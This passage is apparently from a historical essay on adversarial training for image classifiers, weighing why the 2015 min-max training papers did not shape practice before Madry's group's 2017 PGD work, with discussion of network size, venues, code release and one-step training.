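Network size matters less than one might expect for MNIST. Madry's group started with a tiny network, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers and 64 units in its hidden fully connected layer, and repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Four doublings gave the paper's main network, which has 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. In 2015, Shaham and colleagues had used a network with the same numbers of convolutional filters and 200 fully connected units, about a fifth as many, so an experiment close to the 2017 one was already feasible.

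CIFAR-10 was harder. The main 2017 network was a wide residual network, which built on a design first posted in December 2015, a month after the three papers. A version a tenth as wide did nearly as well under PGD, so the width was not essential. It is unclear whether the VGG-style networks of 2015 would have worked as well.

The computation required therefore helps to explain why nobody made multi-step training routine in 2015, but not why nobody tried it on a small MNIST network or why the tests were so weak.

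### Venues, code and follow-up

The strong-adversary paper first appeared with an empty section where the CIFAR-10 results should have been, probably because of ICLR's timetable. ICLR 2016 asked authors to submit a title, an abstract and a draft by 12 November and to post their submission publicly as soon as possible, with a final deadline a week later. Huang submitted the first public version on 10 November, and later versions followed on 12 and 18 November.

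The conference almost certainly did not accept the paper. Its title is missing from the list of accepted papers, and dblp, an index of computer-science publications, lists it only as a preprint. It isn't known whether reviewers rejected it or the authors withdrew it. The conference invited some unsuccessful submissions to its workshop track, but there is no sign that this paper appeared there. The same conference accepted the paper on virtual adversarial training, so the subject itself was not the problem.

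Huang also moved on to other work. Huang's dblp entries for 2016 cover speech detection, the theory of online learning, and activation functions. A method that needs further testing is less likely to spread if its main author is working on something else.

Lyu and colleagues published their paper at a peer-reviewed data-mining conference in 2015. The venue made sense because data miners had their own tradition of research on adversarial attacks, but fewer people who trained deep networks would have followed it than followed ICLR. The paper by Shaham and colleagues did not appear in a journal until 2018, when PGD training was already well known.

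None of this can explain much by itself, because the saddle-point paper also circulated as a preprint for months before its conference, and its public challenges attracted attackers during that time. Goodfellow's and Szegedy's papers began as preprints too.

A lack of software is an even weaker explanation. Huang and colleagues linked to their code in the final version of their paper, and Shaham and colleagues released their scripts. Lyu's group built their method from functions already in Theano, a widely used library at the time. But none of the 2015 groups published a trained network and challenged others to break it. Doing so might have exposed any weaknesses within months.

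### A small change that might have been enough

Results on one-step training after 2017 provide a rough test of these explanations. Wong's group made it work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a random start and a slightly longer step, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did about as well just by shortening the FGSM step. Either would have been about a one-line change to Shaham and colleagues' algorithm.

If so, robust training at this radius needed a way to tell a good one-step recipe from a bad one, rather than more computing power or a better solver. The tests of 2015 could have misled researchers about which recipes were good. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under FGSM can rise while accuracy under PGD collapses, so anyone tuning the step length by FGSM accuracy could have picked a network that fails under PGD.

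Tramèr's group nearly succeeded on MNIST, but their random step differed from the one that later worked for Wong's group. Only a strong attack could have revealed that this difference mattered.

This argument is limited because the 2020 results relied on newer networks and training schedules, and they concern the max norm. Huang's and Lyu's groups mostly used the Euclidean norm at fairly small radii, where one-step training may have worked without changes. If so, a strong test in 2015 might have shown that their networks were already partly robust, which would have been more persuasive than anything in the papers.

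### The case that the papers did shape practice

One can also argue that the 2015 papers did change practice, through the saddle-point paper. An early version of that preprint, by Madry's group, cites the work of Huang's and Shaham's groups in the passage that introduces the restart experiment. There Madry's group describes the earlier work as concluding that the inner problem is difficult, and then reports that it is tractable in practice. The 2017 experiments thus overturned a specific claim that came from the 2015 papers.

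PGD training, the standard practice after 2017, also updates the network on perturbed images alone, like the algorithms of all three 2015 groups. Goodfellow's and Kurakin's groups kept clean images in the loss. The min-max formula gives a reason for leaving them out, and the 2015 papers were the first to offer that reason for deep networks in general.

The evidence that the 2015 papers directly influenced Madry's group is weaker. The group's citations show that they had read the papers by the time they published, but not that they took the formula from them. They cited the standard textbook on robust optimization, as Shaham and colleagues had, and anyone trained in that field could have written down the formula independently. Goodfellow's group and Nøkland had also anticipated parts of the approach.

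The strongest case for the 2015 papers' influence is that they shaped the research question. The 2015 groups wrote down the inner maximization and declared it too hard, which identified the step that most needed testing. Their work affected what people ran only later and indirectly, after Madry's group had tested that step.
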